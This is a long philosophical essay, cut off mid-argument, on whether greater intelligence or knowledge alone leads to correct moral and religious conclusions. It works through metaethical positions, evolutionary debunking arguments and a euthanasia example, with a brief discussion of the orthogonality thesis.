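# Whether greater intelligence or knowledge alone yields correct moral and religious conclusions

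## What the question asks

Philosophers disagree about whether knowing enough and reasoning well enough would by themselves lead a person to the right views about morality and religion. Some think they would, and that people who get these matters wrong have missed a fact or made a mistake in reasoning. Others reply that knowledge cannot settle values. Some philosophers and theologians believe in moral or religious truth but think that seeing it takes something besides intelligence, such as experience, good character or revelation. The moral side of the dispute belongs mostly to metaethics, which Sayre-McCord (2007) describes in *Metaethics* as the study of what moral thought presupposes about reality, knowledge, meaning and the mind. The religious side belongs to the philosophy of religion.

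Suppose a woman with a terminal illness has asked her doctor to end her life. Ruth and Martin agree about her diagnosis, and that she has a few weeks left, drugs no longer relieve her pain, her mind is clear and her wish is steady. They also agree about what has happened in countries that allow euthanasia. But they disagree about whether it is morally permissible for the doctor to end the woman's life. Ruth thinks it is, and Martin thinks it is wrong.

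It is hard to say what more knowledge could do for Martin and Ruth. They may agree less than they seem to. If Martin believes that God forbids taking innocent life and Ruth does not, they still disagree about a question of fact. Even if they agree about God, one of them may have reasoned badly. Martin might believe both that nobody may ever act to hasten a death and that a doctor may switch off a ventilator to let a patient die sooner. If somebody showed him the conflict, he could resolve it by giving up either belief. If he decided that the ventilator must stay on, his reasoning would have improved, but he would disagree with Ruth more than before.

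Now suppose that both are consistent. Either at least one of them has still missed a fact, namely whether the doctor would be doing wrong, or there is nothing left to know. The phrase "they agree on every fact" leaves open which is true. If there are moral facts, Ruth and Martin agree only on the non-moral ones, and the open question is whether those are enough to get them to the moral one. David Hume's remark about passing from "is" to "ought" is the classic reason to doubt it.

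### What "more intelligent" could mean

Ruth and Martin could gain information by reading trials of pain relief or talking to doctors who have helped patients die. They could get better at inference, which includes spotting contradictions, following an argument to its conclusion and weighing probabilities. They could also become more skilled at getting whatever they want.

That last kind of skill is instrumental intelligence, the ability to attain goals, whatever they are. A poisoner who plans carefully and never gets caught has a good deal of it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung explains that Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, relies on this sense of "intelligence".

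People also use "intelligent" to mean something closer to wisdom, which is good judgement about which ends are worth having. In this sense, greater intelligence leads to correct values by definition, because someone with bad ends would not count as highly intelligent. This doesn't help with euthanasia, because an onlooker would have to settle whether Ruth or Martin was right before deciding which of them was the intelligent one.

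A milder way to bring goals into the definition of intelligence is to include the human ability to ask whether one's goals are sensible. This seems fair, provided we don't assume that asking always leads to a good answer. According to Dung, Müller and Cannon argue along these lines that a highly intelligent agent should be able to see that some goals are not worth pursuing. Dung answers that an agent can be able to reconsider a goal but have no motive to give it up, since changing it would usually be a loss when judged by that same goal. This disagreement is substantive, unlike the argument from wisdom. The question worth debating is therefore about information, inference and instrumental skill, with or without the capacity to examine one's own goals.

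### The four links

Somebody who answers "yes" to the question needs four claims to be true together:

1. There is a correct answer.
2. Reasoning from what people can know is able to reach it.
3. Abler reasoners do reach it.
4. Reaching it moves them to act on it.

The claim about action goes beyond the question as worded, because a person can reach a correct conclusion and not act on it. It belongs here because people who hope that intelligence will improve our values usually hope it will improve our conduct too.

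Dung discusses a short version of this chain, which he takes from Olle Häggström and applies to an imagined agent vastly more capable than any human. If there are objective moral truths and they are knowable, the agent would know them. If, in addition, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it, the agent would want to act morally. This version moves quickly from "knowable" to "known". That may be acceptable for an agent of almost unlimited ability, but it is a large step for human beings. A theorem can have a proof that no mathematician ever finds, and people can fail to find an answer that reasoning could reach, even if they are more intelligent than most.

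The whole chain is also less likely to be true than its separate claims. A person who gives each of the four claims an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, should give the whole chain about 41 per cent.

Because the claims are separate, people who answer "no" may have little in common. One thinks there is no correct answer about euthanasia, so further study might well change what Ruth and Martin think but could not make either of them right. Another thinks there is a correct answer but that argument cannot reach it. He will say that Ruth and Martin lack something else, perhaps because they have never sat with a dying person, have not trained their consciences, or have not listened to God. A third trusts reason but doubts that people use it well. She suspects that clever people are often just better at defending what they already believed, which is partly a question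 for psychologists. A fourth agrees that intelligence and knowledge lead to correct conclusions but denies that they are enough to make people act on them. Martin could come to believe that the doctor may act and still vote to send her to prison, because he does not much care about doing what he thinks right.

Philosophers have had the most to explain about the claim that reasoning can reach moral truth. According to Sayre-McCord (1998), in *Moral knowledge*, people doubt that anyone has moral knowledge because moral opinions are very hard to justify and may express taste or preference instead of belief. Defenders usually answer by comparing moral opinions to opinions in logic, mathematics, science, psychology and history. If ethics is like mathematics, a person with a good enough mind could do it by reasoning alone, but if it is like history, intelligence can't make up for missing evidence,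 and a well-informed person has the advantage over one who is merely quick.

### The main positions

Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, divides moral realism into two claims. The first is that people who judge that cruelty is wrong are purporting to report a fact, not just expressing a taste. The second is that there are such facts, so some of these judgements are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) notes that some accounts also require that these facts not depend on human thought and practice. Under that condition, Ruth and Martin could both be wrong, and so could everybody else.

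Non-cognitivists reject the first part. They think moral judgements express attitudes, plans or prescriptions rather than beliefs about facts, so Ruth's "the doctor may do it" expresses something like her acceptance of the act. Error theorists accept the first part and reject the second. They think moral judgements do state beliefs, but that all of them are false because there are no moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that both camps deny that there are moral facts, but non-cognitivists do not conclude that moral statements are false, because they think people who make such statements are not describing anything. An error theorist therefore thinks that intelligence could discover something important about morality, which is that there are no moral facts.

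Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever follows from the standpoint of a valuing or reasoning agent, not facts independent of it. They can accept that there is a correct answer about euthanasia. Whether intelligence is enough to find it depends on which standpoint the truths follow from. If they follow from what any reasoning agent must accept, Ruth and Martin should both be able to work them out. If they follow from what a particular person already values, two flawless reasoners with different values may reach different answers, each correct for the person who holds it.

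The remaining term, motivational internalism, is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, though a stronger motivation may outweigh it. Externalists think the motivation comes from something else, such as a desire to be a decent person, and can be missing. Dung points out that many internalists hold only a conditional version, on which the judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational, or meet some other condition. On that version, a very clever person who doesn't meet the condition could know what is right and be unmoved by it.

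Even the strong version of internalism gives less assurance than it seems to that moral knowledge will motivate people. The usual test case is the amoralist, a person who can write excellent papers on ethics and give others sound moral advice, but feels no pull to follow it. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such people could exist. They say that the amoralist is not making real moral judgements, and is perhaps using "ought" only to mean what other people call obligatory. Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what knowledge will cause people to want. This seems right. If Martin could master every argument about euthanasia and stay indifferent, it makes little difference to the patient whether philosophers count his conclusions as moral judgements.

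### Why the moral and religious answers can differ

On the ordinary reading, "God exists" is a factual claim that there is a being of a certain kind, and it is true or false whatever anyone feels about it. "Cruelty is wrong" has the same grammar, but non-cognitivists think it does not state a fact, and many people who have never heard of non-cognitivism suspect something similar. The claim that there is a correct answer is therefore fairly uncontroversial in the case of God, where atheists accept it as readily as believers, but much disputed in ethics. The serious difficulty in religion is whether reasoning from ordinary evidence can tell anyone which answer is correct. Natural theology is the attempt to show that it can, without help from revelation.

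Someone may think that moral questions can be settled and religious ones can't, or the reverse, or that both can, or that neither can. A philosopher may hold that evidence settles whether God exists but that nothing could settle whether euthanasia is permissible, because there is no fact of the matter. Another may think that we can plainly know by reason that cruelty is wrong, but can't learn about God that way.

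The two questions are connected. For someone who believes that an act is wrong because God forbids it, moral knowledge depends on religious knowledge, and Martin may have been such a person before he lost his religious reasons in the example. Besides God's existence, religious conclusions include judgements about what to do, such as "People ought to worship God", and these are open to the same doubts as other judgements of that kind. A person can also believe in God without responding to that belief. In the New Testament, the Letter of James mentions demons who believe in God and shudder, which makes them a fair religious counterpart of the amoralist.

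### What philosophers believe

David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about several of these positions in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 1,785 people completed it, 23 per cent of the 7,685 invited. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each view. The figures for all respondents come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, and those for metaethics specialists come from Dung.

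| View | All respondents | Metaethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1% | 25.9% |
| Motivational internalism | 41.0% | 41.2% |
| Motivational externalism | 39.3% | 44.8% |

Realism has a clear majority in both groups, though some of that support may depend on the label. PhilPeople also recorded the views of a smaller, partly self-selected set of 1,024 respondents who chose among five more specific positions. Naturalist realism got 31.6 per cent and non-naturalism, which treats moral facts as different in kind from natural ones, got 26.6. Constructivism got 20.8 per cent, expressivism (a form of non-cognitivism) 10.6 and error theory 5.3. Some respondents endorsed more than one position, so at most 58 per cent endorsed either form of realism, a little under the share who called themselves realists when given only two answers. Some constructivists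 may count themselves as realists, although the difference between the samples could also explain a gap of this size.

Philosophers are split on moral motivation, and less sure of their views. About a fifth of respondents skipped the question or said they did not know the issue well enough. Of those who did answer, 11.7 per cent were undecided and 6.3 per cent found the question too unclear, according to PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*. In departments comparable with those that took part in 2009, support for internalism fell from 34.9 to 29.6 per cent, while support for externalism rose from 29.8 to 33.2 per cent.

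Häggström's argument from knowledge to good conduct requires both realism and internalism, and these shares do not show how many philosophers hold both. If the two answers were unrelated, about a quarter would. The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks it clear that being a realist makes a person more likely to be an externalist. The survey did not ask about moral scepticism, the view that moral truths are unknowable, but Dung says this view plays only a minor part in current debates.

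Bourget and Chalmers do not offer any of these numbers as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Their caution applies to the whole subject, since reasoners who start with different views can converge on the same ones and still be wrong.

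## Moral realists on what reasoning can and cannot discover

Socrates, Kant and several philosophers of the past fifty years have thought that good reasoning is enough to reach the main moral conclusions. Aristotle and his followers think that reasoning depends on what a person has already learned to care about, so learning to care about the wrong things can spoil it. Some of the first group are not strictly realists. Alan Gewirth and, on many readings, Kant derive duties from the standpoint of a reasoning agent, which is closer to constructivism. But they argue that anyone who reasons well enough must reach the same answer, and realists in the first group need that claim too.

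### Socrates on wrongdoing as ignorance

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that a man who knows what is best will do it, although most people think pleasure can get the better of him. He supposes for the sake of argument that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. A man who drinks too much tonight and is ill all tomorrow then gets a small pleasure and a large pain. If we say that pleasure overcame him, we are saying that he knowingly took less good because good overcame him, which Socrates finds absurd. He thinks the man misjudged the size of tonight's pleasure, which looked larger than it was because it was near, just as nearby objects look larger than distant ones. A skill of measuring pleasures and pains would have prevented this mistake. Measuring is a kind of knowledge, so Socrates concludes that nobody does wrong willingly.

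If this is right, a person who knows the answer will act on it. But the argument requires a single scale of value. Suppose Martin comes to think that respecting the dying woman's wish matters more than preserving her life, but that neither can make up for the loss of the other. He could see which is better and still feel drawn to the alternative, whereas he would not feel drawn to nine coins if he could have ten. Socrates also assumes that people always pursue what they believe to be best. That is the point in dispute, since a doctor may know the risks of smoking precisely and still smoke.

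Skill at measuring would only get a person what is good for himself, and a careful embezzler might be right about his own pleasures. To get from there to morality, Socrates also needs the claim he defends in the *Gorgias*, that doing injustice is worse for a person than suffering it.

### Kant and Gewirth on what every agent must accept

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant separates duty from the agent's own good. Moral requirements apply to people whatever they want, so he thinks their authority can't come from any desire. It must come from the capacity to act on principles, which every rational agent has. His test is whether you could act on a principle and at the same time will that everyone act on it. Suppose a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. His plan depends on other people keeping such promises. If everyone in need did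 what he does, nobody would believe the promises and he would not get the loan.

The test gives a clearer result for false promises than for euthanasia. Kant used it to condemn suicide by testing the principle that one may end one's life when the future holds more misery than pleasure. Ruth could propose a narrower principle, that a doctor may end the life of a dying patient who is in great pain and consistently asks to die. It is hard to see what would go wrong if every doctor acted on that. She and Martin could therefore both apply the test correctly and still disagree about which principle to test.

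Kant did not expect much moral benefit from superior intelligence. He remarks early in the *Groundwork* that intelligence and wit can do great harm when the will behind them is bad, and that a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous. He trusts reason, but he thinks everyone already has enough of it to know right from wrong without any science or philosophy, and that people often use it to argue themselves out of their duties.

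Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to make the derivation so strict that anyone who rejected the conclusion would contradict himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument of his *Reason and Morality* (1978), which starts from judgements that an agent makes from her own point of view. In outline, she must reason like this:

1. I act for a purpose that I think worth achieving.
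2. I cannot successfully pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being, so these are necessary goods for me.
3. I must therefore have freedom and well-being.
4. Other people should therefore not interfere with my having them, which amounts to saying that I have a right to them.
5. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every agent has it.

Gewirth intends the opening judgement to be one that nobody who acts can avoid. Even a burglar thinks his burglary worth doing, if only by his own standards. Freedom here means controlling one's actions by informed and unforced choice. Well-being includes life and health, security against theft and broken promises, and things that extend what a person can do, such as education and self-esteem. The right in the fourth step is only prudential, since the agent claims it to protect her own interests. It becomes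 moral in the fifth, where she must grant it to everyone. Gewirth concludes that people should respect the freedom and well-being of those their actions affect, and should help them when they can do so without comparable loss to themselves.

He thinks this avoids Hume's objection about "is" and "ought", because it begins with value judgements instead of facts. The last step requires the agent to claim her right as an agent, not as a member of some narrower group. As a course handout from Pomona College (2021) reconstructs his reasoning, if I said that I had rights only because I was American, or male, I would be treating agency as insufficient for having them, but the earlier steps have committed me to claiming them as an agent.

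According to *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024), critics have concentrated on the move from prudential to moral rights. The problem seems to start slightly earlier, when the agent moves from needing something to having a right to it. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that these are different kinds of claim, however great the need. A chess player needs her queen and will do whatever the rules allow to keep it, but she does not think her opponent ought to leave it alone. If she generalises, she concludes that every player needs to protect their own queen, which gives her no reason to spare anyone else's.

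Gewirth answers that an agent who denied having the right would be treating it as acceptable for others to leave her without freedom and well-being, when she has just said that she must have them. But "acceptable" is ambiguous. The chess player finds losing her queen unacceptable in that she will try hard to prevent it, but she does not think her opponent would wrong her by taking it. A ruthless agent can regard the loss of his freedom in the same way without contradicting himself, so the critics look right to reject the step.

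*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* asks the less familiar question of why a prudent agent should claim what agents in general need rather than what she needs for her own projects. It proposes that Gewirth's idea of prudence requires her to identify with the role of an agent as such. This may well be the best way to repair Gewirth's argument, but it assumes a good part of the morality the argument is meant to establish, because she must already see herself as just one agent among others.

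Even a successful version of the argument would show only that rational agents must believe everyone has these rights, not that everyone does have them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this makes no practical difference, because nobody could have a better reason to respect the rights. The argument would also not settle the euthanasia case by itself, since Ruth can appeal to the woman's freedom and Martin to her life.

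### What ideal reasoners would agree on

Michael Smith argues that moral claims are partly claims about what rational people would agree on. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he says that a person has a reason to do something in her circumstances if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it in those circumstances. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which includes making her desires more coherent and unified. Smith also holds that reasons are the same for everybody. So when Ruth says that the doctor has a reason to help the woman die, she implies that all fully rational people, including a fully rational Martin, would want the doctor to do it.

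This would also connect knowledge with action. If Martin believes that a fully rational version of himself would want the doctor to act, but he does not want this himself, his belief and his desires conflict. A rational person would resolve the conflict by coming to want the doctor to act.

However, Smith's analysis does not guarantee that anyone has reasons of this kind, because nobody has them if fully rational people would still want different things. He therefore has to show that their desires would converge. As Hassan (2019) explains in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, part of Smith's evidence is that moral argument has tended to produce agreement in the past. It is hard to see what would force fully rational people to agree, since a person who corrects her beliefs and makes her desires coherent is still working on the desires she started with. Smith can answer that people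 who look for a justification of their desires will revise them much further. They might, but he needs them all to revise their desires in the same direction.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival theories support the same principles: Kant's theory, the view that right principles are those nobody could reasonably reject, and the view that right principles are those whose general acceptance would have the best results. He also predicted that people would hold similar views about what matters if they knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He thought that if this prediction was wrong, we would have reason to doubt that human beings can recognise any truths about what matters.

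The condition about distorting influences is needed because people can agree without having reasoned their way to agreement. Hassan recalls an experiment by M. A. Sherif, who showed people a spot of light that seemed to move in a dark room. They saw quite different movements at first, but their judgements converged when they had to describe them to the group. Nobody would say they had discovered how the light moved. But it is hard to know what counts as a distortion. Ruth may attribute Martin's view to his religious childhood, while he may attribute hers to living among people who fear dependence. If they can identify distortions only by asking who has the wrong answer, no disagreement could count against Parfit's prediction. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee freedom from distortion.

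Bernard Williams doubted that agreement in ethics would show much, even if people reached it. According to Hassan, Williams thought that scientists might come to agree because of how the world is, but that even a moral consensus among all human beings would have some other explanation.

Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek give reason a more specific role. They defend a principle of universal benevolence, taken from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, which requires each person to treat every individual's good as equally important. Sidgwick thought that careful reflection showed this principle to be self-evident. But he despaired because egoism, the view that each person has most reason to pursue his own good, conflicted with it and seemed just as rational. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that the conflict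 can be resolved in favour of impartiality.

These two hopes for agreement do not fit together very well. A review of *The Point of View of the Universe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the book defends act utilitarianism, on which the right act is whichever one does the most good overall, and that Parfit's account of convergence leaves out this view. These philosophers know each other's arguments well and all believe in objective moral truth, but they have reached different theories of it.

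### Aristotle and McDowell on upbringing

Aristotle would not have expected argument to settle moral questions for everyone. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes cleverness as something close to instrumental intelligence, which is admirable when the goal is good and villainous when it is not. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the right goals, which he thinks come from good character acquired by habit. Children become just by doing just things under the guidance of parents and laws, until they enjoy doing them. He warns that lectures on ethics are useful only to people who already have good habits. He also observes that young people can excel at geometry but cannot be practically wise, because wisdom requires long experience of particular cases.

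On this account, an intelligent man with a bad upbringing may follow every step of a moral argument and get nothing from it. If someone tells him that an act would be shameful, he understands the word but does not see that the act is shameful. He therefore lacks the premise a better person would start from, and being better at inference would not supply it.

Aristotle also thinks that people can act against what they know. He says that Socrates' denial of this plainly conflicts with what we observe, although he concedes something to Socrates in his own explanation. When a weak-willed man gives in, he has his knowledge in the way that a drunk has the verses of Empedocles, which the drunk can recite without taking them in. The weak-willed man can say what he ought to do, but he needs better-trained desires to do it.

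An obvious objection is that it is hard for people to tell whether their own upbringing was good. Aristotle had an excellent education by the standards of his city, yet he defended the view that some people are slaves by nature. His education probably contributed to that mistake. Someone who challenged him on whether enslaved people really lacked the capacities he denied them would have been using facts and argument to correct his trained moral judgment. So reasoning may be able to correct some moral errors even if it cannot supply all moral knowledge.

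John McDowell develops Aristotle's view into a modern form of realism. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he describes a kind person as someone with a reliable sensitivity to what kindness requires. She notices that a guest at a party has nobody to talk to, and sees this as a reason to go over. In the circumstances, considerations in favor of staying where she is hardly strike her as reasons at all, rather than as weaker ones. McDowell denies that anyone could turn what she knows into a set of rules that people without her sensitivity could apply. Teasing can be kind to one friend and cruel to another, so a rule about teasing is useful only to someone who can tell which friends it would hurt.

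McDowell compares values to colours. A ripe tomato is red even when nobody is looking at it, but we understand redness only through how red things look to creatures with our kind of sight. He thinks that cruelty is also really there in an act, but that only people with the right sensibility can perceive it. He adds that an act of cruelty deserves our response to it, whereas a tomato merely causes us to see red. Because he ties values to human responses, his realism is weaker than the kind that holds moral truths to be independent of what anybody feels.

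If McDowell is right, a brilliant person could know every non-moral fact about the dying woman and still miss something about her situation that an ordinary nurse sees at once. A colour-blind man can use an instrument to find out which tomatoes are ripe, but McDowell thinks there is no such instrument for morals, because cruel acts need not have anything in common that an outsider could detect. This makes it hard to say what Ruth and Martin should do if each thinks the other has faulty moral vision, since they have no equivalent of the optician's tests that colour-blind people accept. McDowell would reply that nobody can step outside all of his training to check it, in morals or anywhere else, and that this alone is no reason to doubt what we see. He may be right, but a carefully indoctrinated person could give the same reply.

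### Street's Darwinian dilemma

McDowell ties moral facts to human sensibility, but robust realists do not. David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), holds that moral truths cannot be reduced to truths of any other kind and do not depend on our responses or our ability to find them. He also thinks we have moral knowledge, so he has to explain why our beliefs match moral truths. The match would be an odd coincidence if those truths neither depend on us nor cause anything we can observe.

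Street (2006) uses evolution to press this point in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She begins with judgements that people of many cultures and periods accept: that we have reason to do what keeps us alive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, that we should return kindness, and that we should shun or punish people who deliberately harm us. Creatures with the opposite values would have run off cliffs, attacked their young and left few descendants. Widespread values are roughly the ones we would expect if natural selection had strongly influenced them.

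Street thinks natural selection influenced our moral judgements indirectly. It worked on older tendencies, some of which we seem to share with chimpanzees, to feel that a situation calls for a certain response. We inherit these tendencies, rather than beliefs such as that one ought to return favours, and they shaped the judgements that people put into words. She asks us to imagine that we had evolved more like lions, so that males often felt called upon to kill offspring that were not theirs, and females soon afterwards accepted the killers as mates. Our considered moral views would presumably have been very different. Street admits that such claims are speculative, and presents her argument as showing what follows if they are roughly right.

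She then asks the realist how natural selection, which shaped our values, is related to the independent moral truths. If there is no relation, relying on those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Someone might get there, but only by luck, so we should expect most of our values to be wrong.

Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but she points out that we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, together with the non-moral facts. If natural selection distorted all our value judgements, it also distorted the ones we use for testing. This is a problem for anyone who puts his hope in intelligence and believes that centuries of reflection have corrected our values. If people had evolved to kill their stepchildren, as lions do, a brilliant philosopher among them might produce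 a consistent theory of which stepchildren to kill. He could reason better than anyone before him without getting any closer to the truth.

The realist may say that natural selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Parfit once suggested a version of it, in which humans might have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons as cheetahs were for their speed. Street's rival hypothesis is that value judgements helped our ancestors by linking circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. On this hypothesis, people who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore had more surviving children, whether or not the judgement was true.

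Street's explanation needs fewer assumptions than the tracking account, since it does not mention moral truths at all. It is also clearer. Noticing fires and predators helped our ancestors survive because these could kill them, but an irreducible moral truth cannot harm anyone, so it is hard to see why noticing one would have helped. Street's account also explains more. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which many of us now think is mistaken. A realist can hardly say that we evolved this tendency because outsiders really do matter less, whereas Street can say that it directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. She can also explain why nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, while a realist can only insist that it isn't one.

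Realists who identify moral facts with natural ones must also explain how we came to pick out the right natural facts. Street concludes that realism is false, but not that nothing matters. She holds that values depend on our evaluative attitudes, so evolution did not have to match our values to independent moral facts by luck. On this view, what a person has reason to do depends on the attitudes he starts with, and Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula could have reason to torture people.

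### Third-factor replies

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Other realists try to do without it. Enoch grants that our ancestors did not survive by perceiving moral truths. To explain why their beliefs would still match those truths, he proposes a third factor: survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed our ancestors to value what helped them survive. If survival is good, many of the things that promote it are good too, so selection led people towards a fair number of true beliefs, even though their truth played no part in the process. Enoch admits that this explanation still relies on a little luck, since natural selection happened to favour something good.

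Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, makes a similar argument about the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, evolution has led us to many true beliefs, because it made us value pleasure and avoid pain. If it is false, a great many of our values are mistaken, and the realist should admit it. Skarsaune concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries about moral knowledge that realists already had.

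The weakness of these replies is that they use a value judgement to defend our value judgements. Natural selection would have led us to believe that survival is good whether or not it was true. Philosophers who had evolved like ants might think that an individual's life had no value except to the colony. They could reason that the colony's success is good, that natural selection made them value whatever helps it, and that their values are therefore broadly reliable. Their reasoning would be as good as Enoch's, but at least one of the two species would be badly wrong about the worth of an individual.

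Realists can fairly ask whether beliefs in other areas are any better supported, since nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without at some point relying on the senses. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard University course handout, describes a common response of this kind: if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which is much harder to give up. This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks a belief is worthless until we have independently proved its source reliable. But people with bad eyesight can notice the problem when they walk into things, and the ant philosophers have no comparable way to discover that they have gone wrong.

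So the third-factor reply shows that realism and evolution are consistent, and that if our starting points are roughly right, how we got them need not be very mysterious. But it gives no reason to believe that they are roughly right. It also helps little with disputes like the one between Ruth and Martin, because there is no obvious reason why natural selection would have shaped our views about how people with a few weeks to live should die.

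### Reason as a general capacity

The other main reply is that we evolved the capacity to reason because it was useful, but it now takes us well beyond what was useful. Humans can do astrophysics, for example, even though understanding stars didn't help our ancestors reproduce. Our ability to grasp moral truths may be a similar by-product.

Street considers this reply and asks how the underlying capacity arose. If it had nothing to do with moral truth, she thinks it would be an extraordinary fluke for it to produce something as specialised as an ability to detect moral truths, like getting the human eye as an accident of selection for something else. If it already included a basic ability to grasp moral truths, the realist has gone back to the tracking account. De Lazari-Radek and Singer deny that moral insight needs a special faculty. They think general reason is enough, as it is for higher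 mathematics, and that it was useful to our ancestors for ordinary purposes.

Cofnas reports in *The Golden Rule* that these moral realists trust an intuition only if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers reach it independently, and it cannot plausibly be explained as a product of evolution or another process unconnected with truth. They think our preference for our own children fails the last condition, while universal benevolence meets all three. They argue that evolution is unlikely to have produced equal concern for strangers, so reason best explains why some people accept universal benevolence.

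Singer and de Lazari-Radek also hope to defeat egoism in this way. Roger Crisp objected that evolution would favour concern for oneself and one's relatives, which is neither egoism nor universal benevolence. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), they reply that egoism is still much closer than universal benevolence to what evolution favours, because looking after oneself usually improves one's chances of leaving descendants, while making sacrifices for strangers usually reduces them. They call their argument persuasive but not decisive, which seems fair. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that universal benevolence is also open to debunking.

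Crisp has since become more doubtful about egoism, though not mainly because of evolution. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings throw away value for no reason. On the other, they put no special weight on their own good and readily give it up for others. He finds the first group's rationality more open to doubt, and takes this to favour a modest utilitarian principle, on which there is some reason to produce more happiness when all else is equal. He allows that rights or loyalty to friends might outweigh that reason.

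Cofnas attacks the claim that careful thinkers agreed independently. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite versions of the Golden Rule in Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist texts. Cofnas replies that only Christianity treats the rule as the essence of morality, and that none of these traditions took it to mean that we should impartially maximise everyone's good. When Rabbi Hillel told a would-be convert that the whole Torah amounted to not doing to others what you hate, he was using a common form of praise. A search of the rabbinic literature found 80 passages that declare something, such as circumcision, the sabbath or living in Israel, equal to all the Torah or the commandments. Cofnas also explains the rule's popularity without appealing to moral perception. On this account, teachers who wanted people to cooperate noticed that asking them to imagine themselves in someone else's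 place made them behave better. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's own test excludes intuitions that have any good explanation of this sort, evolutionary or not, so the agreement they cite gives them little support.

The comparison with mathematics is also of limited help. Singer and de Lazari-Radek themselves say that ancestors whose arithmetic did not track the truth would have been less likely to survive, whereas nobody gained an evolutionary advantage by holding only true moral principles. Higher mathematics therefore builds on an ability that natural selection favoured for its accuracy. Universal benevolence would have to build on simpler moral judgements, which Street has given us reason to doubt.

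A realist might try to start from very few moral premises. If my pain is bad because of what it is like, and yours is like mine, consistency requires me to think that yours is bad too. General reason is good at such steps, but it still needs the premise that pain is bad. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that hardly any belief has a more obvious evolutionary explanation than this one. Animals that enjoyed breaking their bones would have been unlikely to survive. If an evolutionary origin discredits our partiality to our children, he says, it should also discredit our belief that suffering is bad. Universal benevolence would then require us to be impartial about people's good, but we would have no justified belief about what their good was. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that the principle has no content without a theory of well-being. They suggest that if every such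 theory has a debunking explanation, we can go back to comparing the theories on their other merits. Kahane compares this to members of a cult learning that they were brainwashed into admiring their leader, then going back to arguing about which of his qualities is most admirable.

The best answer to Kahane is probably that we do not believe pain is bad because of an intuition. Anyone with a bad burn can feel what is bad about it, and that feeling is real however evolution produced it. Street replies that if pain is just a sensation, which a person might enjoy with the help of some drug, it is no longer plausible that he must have a reason to stop it. If it counts as pain only because he dislikes it, she argues, its badness depends on his attitude, as she thinks all value does. But a realist can accept that pain involves dislike and still say that a disliked sensation is bad whatever anyone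 believes about it, including the person who has it. This seems to be as much independence from belief as the realist needs.

Kahane warns that any defense of the belief that pain is bad may also defend partiality. That would be so if the defense relied on how obvious both beliefs seem. It is less clear if the defense relies on experience, because a mother may be strongly convinced that her children have a greater claim on her than a stranger does, but no feeling shows her that this is true. A realist who defends the badness of pain from experience has one starting point that does not depend on trusting evolved intuitions. General reason might extend it to the pain of other people and animals, but would not settle whether the doctor may end the woman's life, since Ruth and Martin have agreed from the beginning that her pain is bad.

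## Non-cognitivists on why facts do not settle values

Realists think that Ruth and Martin have one fact left to find, which is whether the doctor may end the woman's life. Non-cognitivists think there is no such fact, so nothing Ruth could learn would show that she had described the act correctly. They still give knowledge and argument a considerable role, and later non-cognitivists give them a much larger one than earlier non-cognitivists did.

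### The argument from motivation

If Martin said that helping the woman to die was a terrible wrong, and then helped without the least reluctance, we would doubt that he had meant it. His beliefs about the dose or the law have no such tie to what he does. Non-cognitivists often build on this difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it, whatever else she wants.
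2. A belief about how things are cannot motivate anyone by itself. She also needs a desire, which is a separate state of mind.
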